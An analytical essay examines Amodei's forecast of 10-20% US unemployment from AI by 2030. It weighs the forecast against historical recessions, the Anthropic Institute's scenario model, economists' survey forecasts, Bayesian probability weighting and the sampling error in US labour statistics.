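In May 2025, Amodei gave Axios a forecast of 10–20% unemployment within one to five years. From a starting rate of about 4%, that would be a rise of 6 to 16 percentage points, or 1.2 to 3.2 points a year if it took the full five years.

Eighteen months later, the rise hasn't begun. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), so the one-year version of the forecast has failed. In the 42 months left until May 2030, unemployment would have to rise 1.7 percentage points a year to reach 10%, or 4.6 points a year to reach 20%.

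The lower speed is ordinary, since unemployment rose by 1.9 points a year in the average post-war rise, but those rises lasted only about two years. The closest match for both speed and duration is 1979–82, when unemployment rose 5.2 points in 42 months. Reaching 10% would take a downturn as long as that one and slightly steeper. Since recessions have raised unemployment nearly this much without AI, 10% unemployment in 2030 wouldn't by itself confirm the forecast. Anyone judging the forecast would also need to know whether the losses were mostly in the white-collar jobs that Amodei singled out.

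The higher speed falls between that of Greece after 2008, where unemployment rose 3.9 points a year for five years, and that of the American Depression, where it rose 5.4 points a year for four. Spending collapsed in both, whereas Amodei imagines job losses alongside fast growth. According to the flow equation, holding unemployment at 20% with normal hiring would require 6.75% of workers to become unemployed each month, compared with about 1.2% now. If workers lost or left jobs at the normal rate, only 4.8% of unemployed people could find work each month, compared with 27% now. In recent American recessions, layoffs soon returned to normal. To hold unemployment at 20%, AI would have to keep eliminating jobs for years or discourage most employers from hiring.

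The unemployment forecast also has to fit Amodei's claim that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Management, professional, sales and office occupations employ 62% of American workers, according to Korinek and colleagues, or about 60% of the labour force. If a fifth of these jobs are entry-level, eliminating half of those entry-level jobs would put 6% of the labour force out of work. Unemployment would then reach 10% only if none of these people found another job or stopped looking. For unemployment to reach 20% the same way, more than half of all white-collar jobs would have to be entry-level. The upper end of the forecast therefore requires large job losses among experienced or manual workers too, perhaps because unemployed people spend less and other businesses lose customers.

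Amodei's possible world of 10% growth with a fifth of the labour force unemployed is even more demanding. If unemployment climbed from 4% to 20% by May 2030, employment would shrink about 5% a year. Output per worker would then have to grow about 16% a year for output to grow 10%. American productivity growth hasn't averaged 4% a year over any five-year period since 1947.

The starting rate of 4.0% may also make the labour market look stronger than it is. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, and unemployment fell only because people left the labour force. Rainey notes that the labour force has shrunk by a million in a year. If all of those million people were still looking for work, the rate would be about 4.6%, though some of them will have retired.

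### From AI's abilities to unemployment

A precedent can't show how capable AI would have to be to cause a given rise. Korinek and colleagues built their model to connect AI's capability to the size of the rise. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company Amodei runs, published it in September 2026. The model divides workers into the 62% in cognitive occupations, whose work AI can affect, and everyone else. It compares the economy in 2030 with one that has no AI, in which GDP grows 2% a year and unemployment stays at 3.8%.

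The three scenarios differ mainly in these assumptions:

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people use AI for | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
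| New human tasks for every 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The model starts with the share of tasks AI can affect, weighted by what employers pay for them. The 14% for 2026 comes from a measure of how people use Claude at work. The next step is diffusion, the share of those tasks that people do with AI. Far more than 10% of firms use AI, but most use it for only a few tasks, so Korinek and colleagues chose a diffusion figure lower than the share of firms using AI.

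Multiplying these shares by the gain per task gives the effect on productivity. In the substantial scenario, the gain is 0.45 in logarithms, which is the same as 57% more output from the same work. Labour receives 60% of income, so the gain in TFP is roughly:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%

GDP rises by more than this, 8.3%, largely because firms also invest in more equipment to do the automated work.

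Displacement depends on whether AI helps a worker with a task or takes it over. In the substantial scenario, AI takes over three-quarters of the 12% of work it affects, or 9% of all work. New human tasks replace a quarter of that, leaving a net loss of almost 7%. The same calculation gives a net loss of 1% in the modest scenario and 27% in the extreme one.

Employers then need fewer cognitive workers but more people in other occupations. If designing buildings becomes cheaper, for example, employers will need more builders. Pay in cognitive work adjusts slowly. Each year, it closes half the gap between its current level and the level that would keep everyone employed. Until pay adjusts, employers don't replace people who quit, and they lay off any workers they still don't need.

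Displaced workers look for jobs in both groups, but an accountant can't immediately become an electrician. In normal times, searching in the other group is about 17% as effective as searching in one's own. Korinek and colleagues keep that figure in the modest scenario, but lower it to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme. Growing occupations also take time to advertise new jobs. Unemployment rises when cognitive employers shed workers faster than other employers can hire them.

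| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other pay, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
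| National unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed, but the national rate is only 11.9%. By then, cognitive workers, including the unemployed ones, make up 57.4% of the labour force, so they contribute roughly 10.3 points to the national rate. The rest of the labour force contributes only 1.6 points, because unemployment in other occupations falls below 4%.

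That puts the extreme scenario near the bottom of Amodei's range. Even 12% unemployment requires AI to do almost half of today's cognitive work, replace the worker nine times out of ten and create no new tasks for people. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model for general readers, adds that this would probably require AI that improves itself. Unemployment is higher if pay adjusts more slowly, but it reaches only 15.2% with the most rigid pay that Korinek and colleagues tested. With fully flexible pay it is 3.1%, but cognitive workers earn 42% less than they would without AI.

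### How the three scenarios compare with the past

In the extreme scenario, unemployment rises by 8.1 percentage points in three and a half years, or 2.3 points a year. That is about as fast as in Sweden, where it rose seven points in three years after 1990. But the scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027, so most of the rise would come in the following two years, at close to four points a year. Greece's unemployment rose that fast after 2008.

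The job losses have no comparable precedent. A 21.5% fall in cognitive employment eliminates about 13% of all jobs, or 3.8% a year. That is more than nine times the yearly loss in American farming between 1880 and 1970, or in manufacturing after 2000. In the substantial scenario, the loss is 0.7% a year, similar to the combined decline of farming and transport occupations between 1940 and 1970. Other employers hired those workers without lasting high unemployment, so the scenario's 4.6% unemployment rate is plausible.

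Output in the extreme scenario is 40% higher at the start of 2030 than in mid-2026, an average growth rate of about 10% a year. The United States has sustained that pace for several years only around the Second World War, when it had millions of idle workers to hire. In this scenario employment is falling, so all the growth must come from higher output per worker. The 5.4% growth in the substantial scenario is much less unusual. American growth averaged almost 6% a year between 1961 and 1966, though the labour force was growing faster then.

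The results are also relevant to Goldman's rule of thumb that unemployment rises in proportion to productivity. Each extra percentage point of GDP growth comes with about 0.25 points of extra unemployment in the modest and substantial scenarios, but 0.6 points in the extreme scenario. Part of the difference comes from assuming that changing occupation is harder in the extreme scenario, which is reasonable when so many people are trying to do it at once.

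Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the model can't show how likely the extreme scenario's 11.9% unemployment is. It also leaves out the fall in demand when people lose their jobs and spend less. Falling demand drove most of the largest past rises in unemployment, so the rate in the extreme scenario could be well above that figure.

In the opposite direction, the model could overstate unemployment because it assumes that displaced workers keep looking for jobs. When Chinese imports displaced American workers, only about a quarter of the fall in employment showed up as unemployment. If the same happened in the extreme scenario, national unemployment would reach only about 6%, but participation would fall by almost four points and just as many people would be without work.

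Anthropic reports that economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about how seriously to take the scenarios. Some thought the extreme one was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up research. In the model, faster research adds very little to growth, even in the extreme scenario.

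In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will need to find a new occupation. In the model, the answers of the 3,259 people who completed every question imply median GDP growth of 5.3% and unemployment of 4.6%. For the middle half of these respondents, implied unemployment ranges from about 4% to 6%. The survey didn't ask for forecasts of growth or unemployment, so these figures are the model's rather than the public's. Someone who expects very capable AI might still doubt that it would double the growth rate.

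### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of the economy and the probability of different levels of AI progress. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and most invited experts didn't complete it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by experience and region.

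Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
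- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can outperform any freelance programmer, paralegal or customer service agent, and do years of research in months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios described what AI could do, and respondents had to judge how quickly businesses would adopt it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

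Their median forecasts for the economy were much less dramatic than the rapid scenario:

| Economists' median forecast | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| TFP growth per year, 2025–29 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Participation rate, 2030 | 61.0% | 59.3% |
| Unemployment rate, 2030 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Unemployment at ages 20–24, 2030 | 9.5% | 11.0% |
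| Working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 10% | 24% |

Even under rapid AI progress, the economists forecast growth of 3.3%, which is no higher than the American average since 1930. They were unsure, with a typical range of 1.2% to 5.5%, but 5.5% is about a third of the growth in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. AI experts and superforecasters forecast slightly faster growth than the economists for the same rapid-progress scenario, at 3.7%.

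Participation was 61.8% in November 2026, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), so the overall participation forecast requires a further fall of less than one point. The rapid forecast requires a fall of 2.5 points in just over three years, to a rate last seen in the 1970s. Participation fell further than that in two months in 2020, but Karger and colleagues expect a fall caused by AI to be more permanent.

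These forecasts imply larger job losses than the unemployment rate alone suggests. Under slow progress, economists expected 5% unemployment and 61.5% participation, so 58.4% of adults would have a job. Under rapid progress, 55.7% would, which means almost 5% fewer jobs. Higher unemployment accounts for less than a fifth of that difference. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it suggests that economists expect AI to push more people out of the labour force than into unemployment.

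The reason economists gave most often for expecting modest growth was slow adoption, as with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some thought that if AI progressed rapidly, unrest or large numbers of people leaving work could reduce growth.

Slow adoption explains only part of the gap between the economists' forecast and the extreme scenario. Economists expected AI to assist with 24% of working hours under rapid progress, not far below the 30% of work that people do with AI in the extreme scenario. As a rough check, if AI does 24% of work and raises productivity on that work only as much as in the modest scenario, the model's formula for TFP gives a gain of 4.3% (0.6 × 0.24 × 0.30). Spread over five years and added to 1% growth without AI, that gain implies growth of 1.9%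 a year, almost exactly the economists' forecast.

Their forecast therefore fits a future in which people use AI widely but it improves each task about as much as it does today. It is hard to reconcile with AI that surpasses people at most tasks, unless the work AI can't do holds back everything else or firms take years to reorganise. Economists may be right to expect such delays, but a sceptic should question this assumption first.

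The economists surveyed relied partly on the historical record, so their forecasts aren't independent evidence that the record applies to AI. A forecaster who starts from a base rate and then becomes more confident because economists agree with it would be counting the same history twice. The survey also closed in February 2026, so the forecasts don't reflect any later AI progress.

The table compares each scenario with its closest precedents. It measures changes in unemployment from November 2026 for Amodei's and the economists' forecasts, and from mid-2026 for the model.

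| Scenario | Implied speed | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: 10% unemployment by May 2030 | 1.7 points a year for 3½ years | US, 1979–82: 1.5 points a year for 3½ years |
| Amodei: 20% unemployment by May 2030 | 4.6 points a year for 3½ years | Greece, 2008–13: 3.9 points a year for five years; US, 1929–33: 5.4 points a year for four years |
| Amodei: sustained growth of 10% a year | 10% a year | China, 2000–10, while catching up; none for a frontier economy in peacetime |
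| Modest: unemployment and growth | Almost no change in unemployment; 2.4% growth | US, most years without a recession |
| Substantial: unemployment | 0.2 points a year for 3½ years | Slower than any post-war US recession |
| Substantial: growth | 5.4% in the final year | US, 1961–66: almost 6% a year |
| Extreme: unemployment | 2.3 points a year for 3½ years, and close to 4 after 2027 | Sweden, 1990–93: 2.5 points a year for three years |
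| Extreme: growth | 15.4% in the final year | US, 1941–43: 17–19% a year, with many idle workers to hire |
| Economists, overall: growth | 2.5% a year | US, 2021–25: 2.4% a year |
| Economists, rapid progress: growth | 3.3% a year | US average since 1930: 3.3% a year |
| Economists, rapid progress: unemployment | 0.6 points a year for about three years | Slower than any post-war US recession |

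## Deciding how far to depart from the record

Several AI scenarios have no close precedent, so a forecaster who relied only on the record would give them almost no chance. That would be a mistake if AI differs from earlier technologies in ways that matter for jobs and output. There are four main arguments that it does, and each has a serious reply. Most of the replies are reasons to expect AI's effects to come slowly, and are weaker evidence of how large the effects will eventually be.

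### Many occupations at once

Spinners, weavers and telephone operators lost their work in different decades, and each time most other employers kept hiring. AI could affect most office and professional occupations at the same time, so an accountant who lost a job couldn't count on moving to a different kind of office job. These occupations employ 62% of American workers. If they lost 5% of their jobs a year and 30% of the people affected were still unemployed a year later, unemployment would rise by about 0.9 percentage points (62% × 5% × 30%). That is more than twice the highest ceiling among the historical cases, even though those ceilings assumed that nobody found other work.

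The usual reply is that work AI can't do becomes more valuable, as construction work does when designs get cheaper. Korinek and colleagues include this effect in their model by assuming that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. When the price of one task halves relative to the rest, employers use only about 41% more of it, so they spend about 29% less on it and have more left for other work, including work by people.

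That assumption is uncertain, because some published estimates imply that tasks substitute for each other easily, in which case cheap AI would draw spending away from human work. The reply also holds only if displaced workers can do the remaining jobs, many of which are physical, and if robots do not soon become able to do them.

### No factories to rebuild

Electric motors raised productivity most in factories designed around them, and it took decades to replace the old factories. AI needs much less new equipment where people use it, so its effects might arrive sooner.

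But more than equipment held firms back. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, yet argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit how fast it transforms society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They group AI with electricity and the internet, and expect slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous.

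These limits can change. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who stop at naming the bottleneck, and they ask whether regulators could make drug testing faster. A forecaster should therefore give today's delays more weight when predicting the next few years than when predicting the 2040s.

New companies could also avoid the delays of old ones. *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by a superforecaster who took part in the survey by Karger and colleagues, argues that the usual models of adoption matter much less once AI can create companies run mostly by AI. Such companies would have no existing operations to reorganise and little trouble hiring. But they would still need customers, suppliers, licences and computing power, and American firms founded after 1978 took two decades to reach even 42% of payroll jobs.

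### Research that speeds itself up

AI may also accelerate the research that improves it. This kind of feedback isn't new. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better computer chips, which power the tools engineers use to design the next chips. AI would be an exception only if its feedback were much stronger.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong it would have to be. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the computing power for training stayed fixed. In a simple version of their model, that happens if:

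d + (e × g) > 1

Here d is the percentage by which research speeds up when existing algorithms are 1% better, leaving aside any help from AI. It is usually well below one, because the easiest discoveries come first. The term e is the percentage by which research speeds up when AI is 1% more capable, and g is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms are 1% better. If d were 0.4, e × g would have to exceed 0.6.

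Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on an index of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15%. AI engineers' reports of how much faster they work imply a gain of roughly 9% since coding agents appeared. The estimate is rough and the gain has been growing, so AI could be below the threshold now and cross it soon.

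*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole economy. In its model, progress in one field of research helps other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, AI does all software research and only 5% of research tasks in other fields, and output becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

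Korinek worked on that paper and also on the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, where faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030. The two results differ because, in the scenarios, physical tasks such as laboratory work hold research back, and the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek and colleagues say their figure is probably a lower bound.

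The strength of the feedback is partly a matter of judgement. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress after AI takes over the research, 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for producing more chips alone. Producing more chips is therefore the route most likely to work, but it is also one of the slowest because it involves building factories.

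Even if AI gets better at AI research, it may not get better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues allow that it might improve mainly at optimising tasks with measurable results. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, and if those models pass, that would be a good reason to take the feedback argument more seriously.

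For a forecast that ends in 2030, time is the bigger limit. If AI took over all software research today, a six-year period would last until the end of 2032. Growth would accelerate before then, but firms would also need time to use the better AI. Research feedback is therefore a stronger reason to depart from the record when forecasting output in 2040 than unemployment in 2030.

### Whether people would get the new jobs

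In the past, displaced workers or their children eventually moved into work that machines couldn't do, much of which was new. AI might learn the new tasks as fast as employers invent them. This is the most important of the four arguments for unemployment, because if it is right, even slow job losses could keep accumulating.

Legal requirements and the need for accountability could preserve some jobs long after AI can do the work. Governments can require a licensed person to prescribe a drug or approve a building, and a company may keep an employee in charge of a decision because it needs someone to answer for mistakes. But such rules protect existing professions better than they create new ones, and competitors will press to relax them.

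Governments would also respond to rising unemployment. Karger and colleagues cite a study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. The programme shortened unemployment by nearly four months on average and raised participants' total earnings by more than $18,000. In their own survey, 72% of economists supported retraining for workers affected by AI, but only 14% supported guaranteeing everyone a job. Retraining helps only if other jobs exist, so it would do little if AI took those jobs too. A job guarantee would hold down unemployment directly, and the public supports it more than economists do.

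The historical record already includes the effects of interest-rate cuts, unemployment benefits and public spending in past recessions. A forecaster who lowers a historical base rate because "the government would step in" counts those policies twice. Policy is a reason to lower the forecast only if governments would do more than they usually have.

### Combining the two views

A forecaster doesn't have to decide whether AI is an exception. The alternative is to estimate the chance of an outcome separately for a world with rapid AI progress and a world without it, then weight the two estimates:

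P = P(rapid AI) × P(outcome | rapid) + P(not rapid) × P(outcome | not rapid)

The vertical bar means "given". Research feedback mainly affects P(rapid AI), and the other three arguments mainly affect P(outcome | rapid).

Take the chance that the monthly US unemployment rate reaches 10% at least once by the end of 2030. Three inputs are needed.

**P(rapid AI): 14%.** This is the average among the economists in the survey.

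The estimate for **P(outcome | not rapid)** is 10%, a compromise between two historical rates. No past year had rapid AI progress, so history is the natural guide. Unemployment has reached 10% in three episodes since 1948, which implies a 17% chance over four years. But reaching 10% from today's 4% would take a six-point rise, and unemployment has risen that much within four years only once, in 2020, which implies a 7% chance.

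The **30% for P(outcome | rapid)** is an assumption, because Karger and colleagues didn't ask for this probability. Their median economist expected 6% unemployment in 2030 under rapid progress, which suggests a figure well below 50%. The scenarios also describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, so in some cases of rapid progress it would reach those abilities too late to affect the outcome. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario supports a higher figure, with unemployment near 12% before allowing for any fall in spending.

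With these inputs:

(14% × 30%) + (86% × 10%) = 4.2% + 8.6% = 12.8%

So allowing for rapid AI adds only about three points to the 10% estimate based on history. The table shows the result for other weights and other assumptions about the effects of rapid AI, keeping the estimate for a world without it at 10%.

| P(rapid AI) | If P(outcome given rapid) is 20% | If it is 30% | If it is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
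| 14% | 11% | 13% | 17% |
| 20% | 12% | 14% | 20% |
| 30% | 13% | 16% | 25% |
| 50% | 15% | 20% | 35% |

Even the highest figure in the table is well below half. A forecaster might think rapid AI would bring a 60% chance of Amodei's 10% unemployment. To consider that outcome more likely than not overall, they would also have to give rapid AI a probability above 80%.

### Whether 14% is now too low

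Since the survey closed in February 2026, AI has improved faster than many forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run that survey, also surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. It asked the panel to forecast the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% success, as measured by the research organisation METR. This length was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and the panel's median forecasts for the end of the year were about three and a half hours. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the panel's survey closed.

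The panel has raised its expectations only a little. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average expert's forecast of AI's importance in 2040 rose by 0.2 on a ten-level scale, and the average superforecaster's by 0.4. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, who focus on forecasting when AI will automate coding, reported in August that their expected dates had moved only slightly earlier (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

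Staff at AI companies are far more confident. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that most of Anthropic's staff think AI could handle at least four-fifths of their present job by 2030, while only one American worker in twenty thinks the same about their own. Staff know the technology well, but much of their work is also unusually suited to it. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff say it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of other Americans.

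We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong the new evidence must be to raise the probability by a given amount. A probability of 14% means odds of 14 to 86. If the progress since February was twice as likely in a world heading for rapid AI as in one that isn't, the odds double and the probability rises to about 25%. If it was three times as likely, the probability rises to about 33%. The progress would have to be about six times as likely for the probability to reach 50%.

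A factor of two seems reasonable for the gains in software. A larger one is harder to justify, because Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario also requires robots that do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people, and progress in coding is only weak evidence of progress in robotics. A weight of 20–30% on the rapid scenario therefore looks more defensible today than 14%, but it raises the chance of 10% unemployment by at most about three percentage points in the middle column of the table.

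A forecaster concerned mainly with office jobs could reasonably leave out robots and ask only whether AI will surpass people at most cognitive work. That outcome is more likely than the full rapid scenario, but the economists' 14% is not the right starting point for it because they were estimating the chance of the full scenario.

Small differences in wording can also matter. Karger and colleagues asked which scenario a panel of experts would consider the closest match, so AI wouldn't have to meet every part of the description. The Institute's earlier survey, announced in *Introducing LEAP*, originally reported a 23% chance of rapid progress. The Institute corrected its report after a reader commented that respondents had actually forecast the share of panellists who would choose the rapid scenario. The 23% and the 14% therefore don't show that experts became more sceptical.

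### Which input matters most

When rapid AI has a weight of 14%, the answer depends most on P(outcome | not rapid). Moving that input from 7% to 17%, the two historical estimates, raises the answer from 10% to 19%. Moving P(outcome | rapid) from 20% to 60% raises it only from 11% to 17%. At a weight of 50%, P(outcome | rapid) matters more, and the same change in it raises the answer from 15% to 35%.

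The rarer an outcome has been, the more its forecast depends on the AI estimate. Annual average US unemployment has not reached 10% since 1948, so the chance that it will by 2030 without rapid AI is about 2.5%. Suppose the chance with rapid AI is 20%. Giving rapid AI a weight of 14% then makes the overall chance 5%, more than half of it from the rapid-AI case. A weight of 50% makes it 11%. For outcomes with no precedent, such as a decade of 15% growth in a rich country, nearly all of the probability comes from the rapid-AI case.

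Because the formula has only two cases, it also hides any effect of moderate AI progress, which it counts as "not rapid". Economists gave moderate progress a 47% chance. If it raised the chance of 10% unemployment from 10% to 14%, the overall chance would rise by almost two percentage points, about as much as if the weight on rapid AI rose from 14% to 24%.

Which of these inputs divides people most varies between surveys. In the forecasts of 2030 GDP growth that Karger and colleagues collected, disagreement about the pace of AI progress accounted for 0.3% of the total variance, and disagreement about AI's effects at a given pace accounted for 16.1%. Sacher and colleagues compared Anthropic's staff with American workers and found that the groups differed mainly in how much they expected AI to be able to do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job expected higher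 unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Economists may therefore disagree mainly about P(outcome | rapid), while an AI company and the public may disagree mainly about P(rapid AI).

### Choosing the past to fit the forecast

With so few comparable cases, a forecaster can get almost any answer by changing the reference class. Steam, electricity and computing provide three cases with no unemployment spike, which puts the probability that AI will cause one at 12.5% after the Jeffreys correction. East Germany's sudden exposure to better-equipped competitors provides one case with one spike, which puts it at 75% after the same correction. Both comparisons are defensible, so someone who knows the results in advance can choose the one that gives the answer they want.

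The same problem affects growth forecasts. *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts*, written by a superforecaster, criticizes others for anchoring on the most obvious base rates and predicts growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. Superforecasters as a group predicted 2.5%. The higher figure relies partly on Hanson's history of growth, which contains only two transitions. The objection that modern American growth is too narrow a reference class would apply even more strongly to those two transitions.

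Forecasters can check their choice of reference class by writing it down, with their reason for choosing it, before they count the cases. They can then ask whether that reason would still convince them if the count had come out the other way. If two classes pass this test, giving each a weight is more honest than picking one.

### Counting recessions twice

The 10% for a world without rapid AI already includes ordinary recessions. Adding another 10% for recessions to the 12.8% would count them twice and give almost 23%, nearly double the right answer.

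The 30% for a world with rapid AI has to include recessions as well, and whether they are already in it depends on where the number came from. Economists' forecasts cover everything they think might happen. The Anthropic Institute's model leaves out business cycles, so an estimate based on it covers only unemployment caused by AI. If the chance of reaching 10% because of AI alone is a, and the chance because of a recession alone is r, and the two are independent, the combined chance is:

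a + r − (a × r)

With a at 22% and r at 10%, the formula gives 30%. Adding a and r would give 32%, because that double-counts the worlds where both happen. The gap is small here but grows with the probabilities. At 60% and 40%, adding gives 100%, while the formula gives 76%.

The two risks may not be independent, though. A recession could speed up job losses from AI, as past recessions did with earlier automation, and a mild recession and moderate losses from AI could together push unemployment to 10% when neither would alone. If AI disappointed, investors could stop paying for data centres, which could also cause a recession. The estimate for a world without rapid AI should include that risk, so a purely historical base rate may be too low for it.

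## Telling a real shift from noise as the data arrive

New economic data should change the probabilities in the last section, but most monthly and quarterly movements are too small to justify a change. US unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026, and productivity grew 2.4% in the year to the third quarter, close to its average since 1947. Both figures are estimates, and their errors are large enough to hide a small effect of AI or be mistaken for one.

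### Unemployment and participation

The unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. A different sample would give a slightly different rate, so a small monthly change may be only sampling error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the 90% confidence interval for a monthly change at about 0.3 percentage points either way when unemployment is near 6%. The fall from 4.1% in October 2026 to 4.0% in November is well within that range.

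The error in a measured change in unemployment is hardly any larger when the months compared are further apart. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Changes in selected labor force indicators* (2025) gives the smallest statistically significant change as 0.26 percentage points over two months and 0.28 over twelve. A real trend keeps adding up, so yearly comparisons can reveal slower changes. If unemployment rose by 0.1 points a quarter, no single quarter's rise would be statistically significant, but the total would be after three quarters.

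Unemployment estimates for smaller groups have larger sampling errors because the survey reaches fewer of their members. To stand out from that noise, a change in the unemployment rate over a year has to be at least 0.34 points for people with a bachelor's degree, 1.5 points for those who didn't finish high school and 2.6 points for teenagers. Recent graduates in occupations exposed to AI are an even smaller group, so estimates of their unemployment rate also have large errors.

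The table applies the yearly thresholds to the latest figures, which come from the Bureau and Money Tracker Daily.

| | November 2025 | November 2026 | Change in points | Smallest significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% | −0.5 | 0.28 |
| Participation rate | 62.5% | 61.8% | −0.7 | 0.40 |
| Share of adults with a job | 59.6% | 59.3% | −0.3 | 0.42 |

Unemployment fell by more than sampling error can easily explain, but the change in the share of adults with a job was too small to be statistically significant. Part of the fall in participation may be artificial, because participation dropped 0.3 points in January, the month when the Bureau updates its population estimates each year.

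Checking for a significant change every month also produces false alarms. With a 90% interval, about one month in twenty will show a statistically significant rise when nothing has changed. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%.

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a stricter test, which signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Even this test gave a false signal in 2024. The three-month average in November 2026 was 4.1%, its lowest in the past year, so the test does not currently signal a recession.

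A large shock would show up quickly. For unemployment to reach 10% by May 2030, it would have to rise by about 0.14 percentage points a month. At that pace, the total rise would exceed the sampling error within about three months. Working out whether AI had caused it would take longer.

### Payroll jobs

The monthly count of jobs comes from a separate survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. The 90% confidence interval for the monthly change is plus or minus 122,000 jobs. The first estimate for November 2026 was a loss of 6,000 jobs, so the true change was probably between a loss of 128,000 and a gain of 116,000. According to Rainey, analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. That is within the range, so the November figure alone doesn't establish that job growth was weaker than expected.

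The Bureau revises each month's figure twice as late replies arrive. It first reported a gain of 29,000 jobs for September 2026, then revised it to 60,000 and finally to 3,000. Once a year it corrects the level of employment using tax records that cover nearly all employers. This correction has averaged 0.2% over the past ten years. With roughly 160 million payroll jobs, that is about 320,000 jobs, more than half the number employers added in the year before October 2026.

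The number of new jobs needed to keep unemployment from rising also changes. US payrolls grew by an average of 47,000 a month from September to November. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says that this is enough by most estimates, because net immigration is close to zero. When the labour force was growing faster, the same gain would have been a sign of trouble. Slow job growth is therefore weak evidence that AI is replacing workers.

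### Output and productivity

The first estimate put annualised productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.6%, and the second, about a month later, put it at 4.9%. Most of the revision came from business output growth, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised by 1.2 points, while it lowered growth in hours by 0.1 points. The government had already raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to Mutikani.

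The 1.3-point revision is larger than most forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth, but before annualising it amounts to only about 0.3% of output per hour. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has found that later revisions typically change its first estimate of a quarter's annualised GDP growth by more than one percentage point.

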